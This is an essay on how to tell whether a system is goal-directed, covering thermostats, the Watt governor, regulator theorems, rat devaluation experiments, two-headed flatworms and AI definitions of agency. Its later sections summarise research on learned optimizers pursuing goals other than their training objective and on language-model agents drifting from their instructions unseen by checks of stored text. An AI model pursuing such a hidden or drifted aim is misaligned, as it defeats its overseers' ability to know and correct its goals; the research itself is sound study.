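In the simplest version, a system holds a state that represents the goal, compares it with the current situation, and changes the situation. Okasha says that some animal behaviour works like this, but he isn't sure that growth does. For the account to cover a tadpole growing into a frog, something in the tadpole's genome would presumably have to represent the frog. Some philosophers have defended that idea, but it is more controversial than the idea that brains represent the world.

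### Testing for a goal representation

A representation of a goal differs from a representation of a fact in what should happen when it doesn't match the world. If a weather report and the weather disagree, the report is wrong. If a customer's order and the plate disagree, the kitchen has to change the plate. So we can't find a goal representation just by looking for a state that matches something outside. Okasha admits that it is difficult to say exactly what representing a goal involves, but four questions help:

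- Can we tell the state apart from the machinery that acts on it?
- Does something in the system compare it with the present situation?
- If we change it and nothing else, does the behaviour change to match?
- Can the system be in this state when the end doesn't exist or never comes about?

The position of a thermostat's contact passes all four tests. We can move the contact without touching the metal strip or the heater. The strip compares the room's temperature with the setting by touching the contact or not. If we move the contact from 20 degrees to 18, the room settles about 2 degrees cooler. If the heater is too weak to warm the room above 16 degrees, a contact set at 20 stays there and the heater keeps running, so the contact stands for a temperature that the room never reaches.

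The contact's position means 20 degrees, even though it does so only in combination with that particular strip. A word's meaning also depends on the language it belongs to. For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German.

In the bacterial loop with four reactions, which provides integral feedback, the rate μ at which the cell makes the reference molecule does the same job as the contact. The comparison happens when the two kinds of molecule destroy each other. If θ stays at 2, doubling μ from 10 to 20 moves the level of the regulated molecule from 5 to 10. If the cell can't make enough of the regulated molecule to exceed 4, μ stays at 10 and unused reference molecules pile up. The rate μ is harder to tell apart from the rest of the mechanism than a contact is, since it depends on a gene and the machinery that reads it. Still, anyone who says that the contact represents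 20 degrees has little reason to deny that μ represents five molecules.

A water tank passes one of the tests, because if we change only the inflow, the level changes to match. But nothing compares the inflow with the level, so the tank has no goal representation. The same is true of a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest somewhere else if we tilt the bowl.

If these tests are the right ones, goal representations are common and can be very simple. Okasha's proposal is then close to a version of the feedback account in which a system has a goal if it contains a set point that it compares with the present situation. The comparison would also be the most important thing to look for, although it is hard to find in some machines.

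### The Watt governor

The Watt governor, which Nagel used as an example, has no dial for setting a target speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, which spread out as the spindle speeds up. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the engine gets less steam as they spread. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that the governor controls the engine's speed without representing it, and that minds might work in a similar way. Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms represents the speed.

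When the speed is steady, the angle follows from it exactly. If the arms have length *l* and the spindle turns at ω radians a second, they rest at the angle θ from the vertical for which

cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long hang at 30 degrees when the spindle turns about 45 times a minute, at 45 degrees when it turns about 50 times, and at 60 degrees when it turns about 60 times.

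Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they describe one without using the word. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so the designer added arms to turn the speed into an angle that can move it. Van Gelder also argued that one thing doesn't represent another just because the two are correlated. Bechtel agrees, but also requires that some other part use the first thing as a stand-in for the second, as the valve uses the arms' angle as a stand-in for the speed. For similar reasons, researchers describe certain cells in a frog's eye as bug detectors. The cells respond to any small moving blob, but the frog uses their signals to catch bugs.

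Van Gelder then denied that the angle of the arms even correlated properly with the engine's speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel replies that a representation can be out of date or wrong. He cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument that an instrument built to detect radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if every alarm it gave was false. Van Gelder's last and, he thought, deepest objection was that the speed and the angle continually determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the concept of representation. Bechtel sees no reason why one thing can't stand for another that it also affects.

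Bechtel has the stronger argument, although his standard for representation is easy to meet. By that standard, the strip in a thermostat represents the temperature of the room. But both philosophers were arguing about the engine's *current* speed, which is a fact about the engine, while Mayr's question was about the goal.

For contrast with the real governor, van Gelder imagined a computerised one that measures the speed of the flywheel, compares it with the desired speed, works out how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. This machine would have to store a representation of its goal, the desired speed. The real governor has no step that uses a stored speed, so we have to ask what fixes the speed at which it holds the engine.

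The linkage between the arms and the valve mostly determines the speed at which the engine settles. Suppose the engine's usual load requires a half-open valve, and the linkage half-opens the valve when the arms are at 45 degrees. The engine then settles at about 50 turns a minute. If an engineer adjusts the linkage so that the valve is half open at 60 degrees, the engine settles at about 60 turns a minute. The linkage therefore passes the test that changing it alone changes the behaviour.

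However, the linkage doesn't compare the arms with any particular angle. Suppose it opens the valve fully at 30 degrees, closes it at 60 and moves it evenly in between. We could say that the governor compares the arms with 45 degrees and adds or removes steam accordingly, or that it compares them with 60 degrees and opens the valve in proportion to the shortfall. Both descriptions fit, but they give the governor different goals. A heavier load also needs more steam, so the arms hang lower and the engine runs more slowly. The linkage relates speed to steam, and an observer picks out one speed as the desired one. So the governor probably represents the engine's speed, but it doesn't represent a goal.

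Bechtel calls the governor's representation a low-level one. He mentions the view of the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, among others, that higher-level representations become necessary when the things an agent is dealing with are absent, as in long-range planning. Goals are often absent in this sense. This creates a difficulty for a definition Bechtel quotes from the computer scientist Allen Newell, which says that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes in X, its behaviour depends on Y. The steam valve's behaviour depends on the engine's speed, but a salmon's behaviour can't depend in the same way on a stream that no longer exists. Millikan's approach handles the salmon better because it is based on what the inner state is for and doesn't require the stream to be there.

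### Two theorems about models

People often cite two theorems as proof that a regulator must contain a model, but neither shows that it must contain a model of its *goal*. If one did, Mayr would have a mathematical argument against the feedback account.

Roger Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, under a title stating that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They considered a system that can be in various states and a regulator that responds to them. The state and the response together determine the result. For example, a house might reach these temperatures, in degrees:

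| Response | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 35 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 |
| Cool | −10 | 5 |

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it makes the results vary as little as possible. They measured the variation by entropy, which is zero when the result is always the same. If cold and hot days are equally common, and a regulator that heats on cold days and does nothing on hot ones always produces 20 degrees, the entropy is zero. A regulator that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to heat produces 20 degrees half the time, and 5 and 35 degrees a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

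They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose a regulator sometimes heats on cold days and sometimes does nothing, with different results. It isn't one of the best, because it could make the results less varied by always producing whichever of the two is already more common. If two responses to the same state give the same result, the regulator needs only one of them. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

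A regulator that does nothing on cold days and cools on hot ones always produces a temperature of 5 degrees. The entropy of its outcomes is also zero, so by this measure it is as good as the one that always produces 20. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine which temperature is the goal, let alone whether anything in the regulator represents it.

Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, restate the good regulator theorem as the claim that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. Their version goes beyond the proof, because a rule such as "heat on cold days" contains hardly any information about how weather or houses work. They also point out, correctly, that a thermometer can't regulate a room unless it is connected to something that returns the room to a set point, but the theorem doesn't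 supply the set point.

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in 1976 for linear control systems, is more demanding. They showed that a controller can bring the error all the way to zero, and keep doing so even if the machinery it controls changes slightly, only if it responds to the error and contains a copy of the process that generates the outside disturbances. In their theorem, this internal model reproduces how the outside signals change, although Alicea and colleagues describe it as simulating the regulator.

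Integral control is the simplest example. A running total of past errors stays constant when the error is zero, so it can match any constant disturbance, such as a steady cold spell. It can keep up with a steadily growing disturbance only if some error remains. Suppose a house again loses one unit of heat per degree of difference, and the outside temperature falls by 1 degree an hour. The heater must then supply one more unit each hour. If it supplies half a unit for every degree-hour of accumulated error, the error has to stay at 2 degrees for the heat to rise fast enough, and a thermostat set to 20 will hold the house at 18. To remove this error, the controller also needs a running total of the running total, which can keep growing steadily when the error is zero.

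These totals contain information about the disturbance, but they don't identify the goal. When the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the outside air is 0, the running total has to settle at a value that supplies 20 units of heat. When the setting is 15 and the outside air is −5, it settles at the same value. Someone who could see only the running total couldn't tell whether the thermostat was set to 20 or 15.

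The principle does apply to targets that change. If a thermostat's target rises and falls smoothly each day, the thermostat needs something inside it that oscillates once a day to follow the target perfectly. But this oscillation models how the target changes, and the same oscillation would work for a large daily swing or a small one.

Baltieri, Virgo and colleagues restated both results in 2025, showing that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals arrive. These beliefs may be trivial, so very simple regulators can succeed without containing anything we would ordinarily call a model. The observer supplies the interpretation, so the result doesn't show that a separate part of the machine holds the beliefs. The theorem also assumes the task, meaning which outcomes count as success, so a goal representation has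 to be found by experiment.

### Rats and spoiled rewards

Psychologists designed the outcome devaluation test for this purpose. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a well-known version in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. After the training, they let one group eat the earned kind and the other eat the free kind, then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, until each group developed an aversion to the pellets it had eaten. Adams and Dickinson then let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced any pellets. The rats that disliked the earned pellets pressed less than the rats that disliked the free ones.

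Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and both had learned to dislike a familiar food. Correction during the test can't explain it either, because no pellets arrived, so the rats couldn't press the lever, taste something unpleasant and stop. They must have combined two things they had learned at different times: that the lever produced a certain pellet, and that this pellet was now bad. A rat that had learned only to press whenever it saw the lever would have kept pressing as before.

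The rats might instead have associated the lever itself with the pellet, so that a disgusting pellet made the lever less attractive to approach. Dickinson and other colleagues tested this in 1996 by training rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. When they devalued one of the foods, the rats mostly stopped pushing in the direction that had earned it. Since both foods were associated with the same pole, the rats must have connected each food with a particular movement.

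The same behaviour can also stop depending on the goal. Adams reported in 1982 that rats reduced their pressing after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets in training, but not if they had earned 500. With more practice, the pressing had apparently become a habit. Before the devaluation, both groups pressed a lever and ate pellets, so an observer could not have told which group was pressing *for* the pellets.

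A thermostat passes a simple version of this test. If someone turns the dial down while the heater is on, the heater goes off immediately, without first overheating the room. Ashby's homeostat would fail it, because it changes its connections only after a magnet has swung too far. Unlike the thermostat, the rat has learned something about what its own action produces. A thermostat has no information about whether its heater warms the room, and if someone connected the switch to an air conditioner instead, the thermostat would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely.

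Okasha reports that Dickinson set out two criteria for goal-directed behaviour in 2001. The animal's action must depend on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and on the causal relation between the action and the outcome. If an experimenter makes food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson thinks rats meet both criteria. He and other psychologists reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour of this kind, which corresponds to what Mayr called purposive. Mayr would call an insect flying toward a light goal-directed, but these psychologists would not.

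Okasha accepts that some kind of learning may be necessary, but thinks the causal criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to reason that doing one thing will produce another. He proposes instead that behaviour is goal-directed, in the psychologists' sense, when it is so flexible and complex that it can't feasibly be explained without appealing to beliefs and desires. He says this criterion is vaguer, and it also depends on how good we are at thinking of other explanations.

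The jumping spider *Portia* shows how easily we can mistake a simple rule for planning. It hunts other spiders and often takes a long detour to reach them, during which it loses sight of its prey. Because it seems to scan the terrain carefully before setting off, it looks as if it has its prey in mind and is planning a route. Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, says that experiments have revealed no planning. At each moment, the spider chooses its direction based on whether it can see horizontal lines, and this rule happens to lead it along the most direct route.

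The rule explains how the spider chooses a path, but not why it keeps hunting when the prey is out of sight. The spider may still represent the prey internally, even if it doesn't represent the route. To find out, one would have to change what the spider is hunting and see whether the detour changes too.

The same caution applies to the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing when a predator approaches its young. The display changes with the predator's position and movement, and the researcher Carolyn Ristau argues that the best explanation is that the bird wants to lead the predator away. She may be right, but her evidence is that the behaviour is flexible and well timed, and *Portia* looked like a planner for the same reasons.

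### Worms that regrow two heads

Growth is the hardest case for Okasha's proposal, since it doesn't involve actions such as pressing a lever and often happens without a brain to guide it. The most interesting evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, and then stops.

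Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, interfered with this process in genetically identical worms. They put middle pieces in a solution of octanol for about three days, then moved them to plain water. Octanol blocks gap junctions, which are channels that let charged particles pass directly between cells. It washes out of the worms within a day. After three weeks, 25% of the worms had a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes and no clear shape.

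When Durant and colleagues cut both heads off the two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 worms grew two heads again, and this continued through repeated cuts over several months. It also continued when the worms split in two by themselves, which is how they usually reproduce.

When Durant and colleagues cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, 23% grew two heads. This was the more surprising result, because researchers would ordinarily assume that the treatment had not worked on these worms. The table gives the results for each kind of worm and each treatment after cutting.

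| Worms before cutting | Treatment after cutting | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treated | Octanol | Nearly 600 | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| One-headed after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| One-headed after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| One-headed after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
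| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |

SCH-28080 is a drug that blocks an ion pump, which changes the voltage across cell membranes. Durant and colleagues tried it because voltage was the only difference they had found between the altered one-headed worms and worms that had never had octanol. The two kinds did not differ in their tissues, the distribution of their stem cells or the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails. But when the worms were stained with a voltage-sensitive dye, the voltage pattern in the altered worms' tails resembled that of a head. The drug turned about a third of the two-headed worms back into one-headed worms, which still grew one head after at least four more rounds of cutting. All the two-headed worms that received only the solvent stayed two-headed.

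The voltage evidence covers only the outermost layers of cells, because the dye doesn't show deeper ones. Researchers also mostly measured worms that later grew two heads, so the results don't show whether voltage predicts which altered worms will do so. Chance seems to play a large part, because neighbouring pieces of the same worm can turn out differently.

### Is the number two stored anywhere?

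One interpretation is that the voltage pattern is a stored goal. *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing* defines a worm's "target morphology" as the anatomy at which regrowth stops. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls this target the set point of a feedback process that controls anatomy, and counts it as a memory that experience can rewrite. According to *Bioelectric networks*, the number of heads depends on the state of an electrical circuit that defaults to one and that researchers can reset to "read" two. *Darwin's agential materials* goes furthest, saying that the same cells can hold several representations of the target body.

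The altered one-headed worms are the best evidence for this view. Their inner state differs from that of ordinary worms, and the difference concerns an anatomy that doesn't exist yet and may never exist if nobody cuts them, so they seem to pass the test about absent ends. The drug's effect is also some evidence that changing the state changes the behaviour, though a drug that blocks an ion pump may well have other effects.

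However, a hidden state that leads to a certain result doesn't necessarily represent that result. A crack inside a cup may make it break into two pieces one day, but the crack doesn't represent two pieces. This work has no evidence that a worm compares the number of heads it has with the number it is supposed to have.

The main rival explanation needs no such comparison, because the signals around each wound could determine whether it becomes a head or a tail. *An insight into planarian regeneration* identifies the Wnt pathway, a chain of chemical signals, as the key regulator. Worms grow heads at any wound when researchers suppress a gene in this pathway called *β-catenin-1*, and grow extra tails when researchers silence the genes that inhibit the pathway. *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms* likewise describes a self-organising network of signals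 that give stem cells their position in the body. On this view, both ends of a two-headed worm have become front ends. After each cut, both wounds are again near head-making tissue, so two heads grow back without any stored record of how many heads to grow.

Worms with other numbers of heads support this explanation. *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?* describes cross-shaped worms with four heads and interprets them as having copies of the head-to-tail axis. It also describes worms that became "front" in every direction after researchers suppressed *β-catenin*. It is hard to say what number of heads such a worm would have as its goal.

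Voltage could still matter without being a memory if it only moves a chemical to where it is needed. *Head removal enhances planarian electrotaxis* describes an older model in which the brain produces a negatively charged molecule that prevents heads from forming, and the voltage difference along the body pulls this molecule toward the tail.

The explanation Durant and colleagues propose for their results also fits awkwardly with the idea of a new stored goal. In their model, a signal that passes from head to tail normally ensures correct regrowth. In the altered one-headed worms, the unusual voltage in the tail disrupts this signal, so a wound produces a head or a tail at random. On this account, the worms have lost something that used to guide regrowth, rather than acquired the goal of growing two heads, or of doing so a quarter of the time. Only worms that already have two heads reliably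 grow two heads again.

A further experiment could help to separate the two interpretations. An experimenter would cut the middle piece from a two-headed worm, leaving a wound at each end, and graft a head onto the side of the piece. If the piece compares its number of heads with a stored target of two, it should grow only one more. If each wound responds to its own surroundings, both wounds should grow heads. The older model implies that the grafted head might suppress head growth at the wounds, and the experiment would be decisive only if it did not.

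### What this means for a goal in the DNA

The consequences for Mayr are the same whichever interpretation is right. Worms with the same genome reliably grow one head or two after a cut, depending on what happened to them or their ancestors, so the DNA sequence alone doesn't determine the number of heads. Head shape can also vary without a change to the genome. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol made worms of one species grow heads shaped like those of three others.

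According to *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, some planarians have very messy genomes because they reproduce by splitting, which lets mutations build up, but they still almost always regrow the right anatomy.

The genes are still necessary. *Darwin's agential materials* points out that the genome specifies the ion channels that make up the electrical circuit, while experience determines the circuit's state. A defender of Mayr could add that one head is the normal result and that any other result requires a drug.

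Mayr could also call the worm's altered state a somatic program, since it is material and exists before the next cut. This would preserve his claim that something in the body must precede the process it directs. But the blueprint, if there is one, would then be in the organisation of the tissue, which a brief treatment can change permanently. The blueprint for the normal single head may also be there. A planarian that begins life as half of another worm inherits a piece of its parent's body along with the DNA, and that piece already has a front and a back.

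## How to judge whether a system is goal-directed

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stops in the same corner of a kitchen every afternoon. The corner might be its goal, or just where the battery runs out. We could carry the robot to another room and see whether it goes back. We could look in its memory for something that stands for the corner, change it, and see where the robot goes next. Or we could ask the manufacturer what the robot is supposed to do.

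Rosenblueth, Wiener and Nagel would have moved the robot and watched. Mayr would have wanted to know about its program.

### Disturbing it, altering it and tracing its history

The most useful disturbances separate goals that normally go together. If a robot's charging dock stands in the corner, moving the dock into the hall shows whether the robot was heading for the dock or for the corner. Perdeck did the same with starlings by flying them to Switzerland, which separated their heading from the place it normally leads to. But a test can separate only the goals the experimenter has thought of. A robot that follows its dock into the hall may be homing on the dock's infrared signal, in which case it would also follow a lamp that gave the same signal. The response to a disturbance can also mislead. A marble in a bowl rolls back after a push without having a goal, and a robot with a jammed wheel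 may have a goal but never reach it.

Altering an inner state can identify a system's goal even if the system never reaches it, but the alteration has to be precise, because cutting a wire would also change where the robot stops. If someone changes the stored position of the dock and the robot goes to the new position as reliably as it went to the old one, steering round chairs on the way, the stored position probably represents its goal. The drug experiment on two-headed flatworms is weaker evidence because the drug's effects may have been less precise. Failing to find a goal state proves little, since the state may be spread over many parts, as the thresholds for shivering and sweating seem to be.

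Knowing a system's history helps us to recognise malfunctions. A thermostat jammed at 35 degrees and one set to 35 may heat a room in the same way, but nobody chose the temperature of the jammed one. History can also reveal a hidden difference. For example, researchers could tell which normal-looking flatworms might grow two heads because they knew which ones had spent time in octanol. But a system doesn't have to pursue what its designers intended. The Mark 24 torpedo, for example, pursued noise, although engineers designed it to sink submarines.

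### Definitions based on behaviour

Researchers in agent foundations try to define agents and goals mathematically, often because they worry about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Their definitions fall into two groups, which differ in much the same way as Wiener's definition and Mayr's.

*The ground of optimization*, a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, uses a behavioural criterion. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from any of a larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. One example is a computer program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with the guess *x* = 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, the guess still converges to about 1.414. A set of rolling billiard balls doesn't meet the definition, because moving one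 of them changes where the balls come to rest.

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley meets the definition. He then imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Without the robot, a barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but the robot could lift the ball over it. Flint concludes that the ball alone optimizes weakly and the ball with the robot optimizes strongly, with no sharp line between them. Nagel would not have called the marble even weakly goal-directed. But Flint doesn't quite contradict him, because Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. He counts a tree as an optimizing system, since it can grow back after being cut down, but not as a goal-directed agent.

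Flint doesn't say exactly where the smaller class begins, but his idea of *retargetability* may help. A few tiny changes to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place, but generally no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. He puts the tree in between, because giving its leaves a new shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells. Living things may sometimes be easier to retarget than this, since three days in octanol gave some of the flatworms a new end state without changing their DNA.

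MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and one of them, equally often the left and the right, contains cheese. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, while a random guess gives it 0.5. The score is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

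0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

By the same calculation, a thermostat that always turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one scores 0.69. A marble gets the same score if we count its direction as a choice, because it always rolls toward the bottom of the bowl. The measure therefore excludes the marble only if we have already decided that the marble doesn't choose. MacDermott and colleagues admit that the score depends heavily on which variables we pick. Anything that behaves predictably even gets the top score if we define its goal as doing exactly what it does.

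The researchers also tested the measure in a simulated world where the agent had to reach a goal area one to four squares long. As the area grew, the score for the real goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. When they had a computer search for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

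A theorem in the same paper shows why we often can't tell means from ends by observing behaviour. If reaching the kitchen is the only way a mouse can affect whether it gets food, its score for reaching the kitchen will be at least as high as its score for getting food, even if it cares only about the food.

### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition is meant to exclude things that produce a good result by accident. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

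They too use a mouse, this time on ice. It chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left gives it a 0.7 chance. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches to left passes the test, while one that has only a habit of going right fails. This resembles Dickinson's requirement that a goal-directed action depend on what the action brings about.

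The mouse's response to the ice could mean that it cares about being on the right-hand square or that it cares about the cheese. To find out which, an experimenter can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, for example by giving the mouse the same amount on every square. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if a cooler replaced the heater. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it is an agent. Their procedure can be carried further for this larger system:

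1. **Disconnect the switch from everything.** The designers now have no reason to prefer one wiring to another. Their earlier change of design was therefore a response to what the switch does.
2. **Make the household's comfort independent of the room's temperature**, for instance by giving everyone heated clothes. If the designers no longer mind whether the device heats or cools, the temperature was only a means to comfort.

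The procedure thus identifies the switch as the point where the system makes a decision, and comfort as its objective. The 20-degree setting only serves that objective. This supports Mayr's view that people outside the thermostat supply its goal, but it is awkward for his view that the origin of a program doesn't matter. For Kenton and colleagues, the origin often matters a good deal because they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

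If the starlings' winter quarters moved, natural selection might in time give young starlings a different heading. By the same reasoning, the starlings and natural selection together would then adapt as the thermostat and its designers do, even though natural selection doesn't aim at anything. Kenton and colleagues warn that their procedure can produce false positives when its assumptions fail. One assumption is that agents choose whatever best serves their objective, which natural selection doesn't do.

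### Definitions based on what is inside

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer by its internal process rather than its behaviour. A system qualifies if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a way to do that was carried out by the person who designed it.

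What a system is *for* can differ from what it pursues. Training selects neural networks that do well on a task, but the resulting network may pursue something else, or nothing. Suppose someone trains a network to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will do equally well. If the next maze has a blue door and a red chair, the first will go to the door and the second to the chair. We can't tell from its training which network we have, because the training was the same for both. Similarly, evolution favours leaving descendants, but some people decide not to have children.

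Hubinger and colleagues agree with Mayr that behaviour doesn't make a system goal-directed, but unlike him, they require the system to search through alternatives. A program in Mayr's sense can produce one fixed sequence, like the goose's pull, without any search. Hubinger and colleagues think most organisms, including plants, merely follow rules that evolution selected beforehand. They are also more willing than Mayr to include machines. It's less clear why search should be necessary. A thermostat has a set point without searching for anything, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

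### Six systems compared

The table applies these definitions, and the older ones, to six systems. "Flatworm" means the regrowth of a worm's missing parts.

| Account | Torpedo | Thermostat | Marble in a bowl | Young starling | Homeostat | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback, 1943 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, toward a heading | Yes | Only if errors in the anatomy guide growth |
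| Mayr's program, 1992 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goal representation | Of equal signals, not of a ship | Yes | No | Of a heading | Of a limit | Not established |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flint: optimizing system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, toward suitable ground | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts to new effects | Only with its designers | Only with its designers | No | No evidence | Yes | Untested |
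| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | No | No | No | No evidence | Arguably | No evidence |

Only Flint's definition includes the marble, though Rosenblueth and Wiener might also have had to include it once they dropped their energy requirement in 1950. The accounts are most evenly divided on the thermostat. Those that exclude it do so for different reasons: it is an artefact, it has no needs, it doesn't adapt to a new heater, or it doesn't search. The disagreement isn't about how the thermostat works, so examining its mechanism wouldn't resolve it.

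Mayr's account and the self-maintenance account agree about all six systems. They disagree about the Pacific salmon's last journey, which fits a program better than self-maintenance.

The homeostat does surprisingly well on these tests. It adapted when Ashby reversed one of its connections. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system adapts to this kind of change, and they don't require the adaptation to be intelligent. The homeostat also searches, but it does so by trying out connections, whereas Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that compares options internally. They do count learning algorithms as optimizers, and the homeostat resembles one, so it arguably qualifies as an optimizer.

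The uncertain verdicts on the flatworm have a different cause. The definitions are clear enough in this case, but some evidence is missing, and more experiments, such as the head graft, could supply some of it.

### Measurements on trained networks

Neural networks are useful test cases because researchers can disturb them and can inspect and change their internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, on text mazes. The model was shown the whole maze and chose one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it wasn't relying on a particular layout. It did worse in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but Arghal and colleagues note that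 such failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal.

They then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model always collected it and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time.

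Counting the keys the model collected can't show whether it had a second goal of collecting keys. The instructions explained what keys and doors did, so the model may have expected to need the key later. If so, it would have had only the goal in its instructions and a false belief about how to reach it.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes, small programs that learn to read information from a network's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The activity contained more about the layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in words about its next step, and more about the next move afterwards. The model's actions were broadly consistent with these maps. This is some evidence of a goal representation, but the model had just read text containing the goal, so we would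 expect its activity to hold some trace of it. Reading an internal state also doesn't show that the state guides behaviour. To test that, researchers have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports experiments of this kind on a simpler agent, which learned to reach a goal in a simulated space. The agent has an internal code for each place and for the goal, and it tends to move toward places whose code resembles the goal's. When researchers gave a patch the same code as the goal, the agent often made a detour through it, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave one of four rooms a code opposite to the goal's, the agent found a way round that room, although the rooms themselves hadn't changed. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, but the results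 are better evidence of an inner goal than any number of successful journeys.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also provides some evidence of internal search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network seems to form plans for the boxes and evaluate them before it moves. It formed plans even when the researchers removed the player from the level, which left no moves for an observer to interpret. This fits part of the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which also requires an explicit objective that the network uses to score its plans. A plan for moving a box isn't such an objective.

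A stored goal can also lose its influence. Agents built from language models usually keep their instructions as text, followed by a growing record of what they have done. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that the instructions have less effect as this record grows, and that the agent may then drift toward a different aim. They recommend repeating the instructions at intervals. If the agent does drift, someone who checks only the stored text will find the original goal and miss the change.

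### Is there a fact to find?

All these tests assume that goal-directedness is a real property of systems. Okasha doubts this, partly because the processes that people call goal-directed have such different mechanisms. He also points out that biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", although they constantly talk about functions. Psychological experiments also suggest that people tend from an early age to see purposes where none exist. If a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's growth and the immune system's production of T cells have nothing in common except how we react to them, then we project goals onto nature.

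The psychological evidence that people are biased toward seeing goals does little to show that goal-directedness is a projection. People also see faces in clouds, but that doesn't make real faces a projection. The bias is a good reason to test our impressions, and some will pass. Okasha's point about the variety of mechanisms is harder to answer, because it would still hold if everyone's judgement were perfect.

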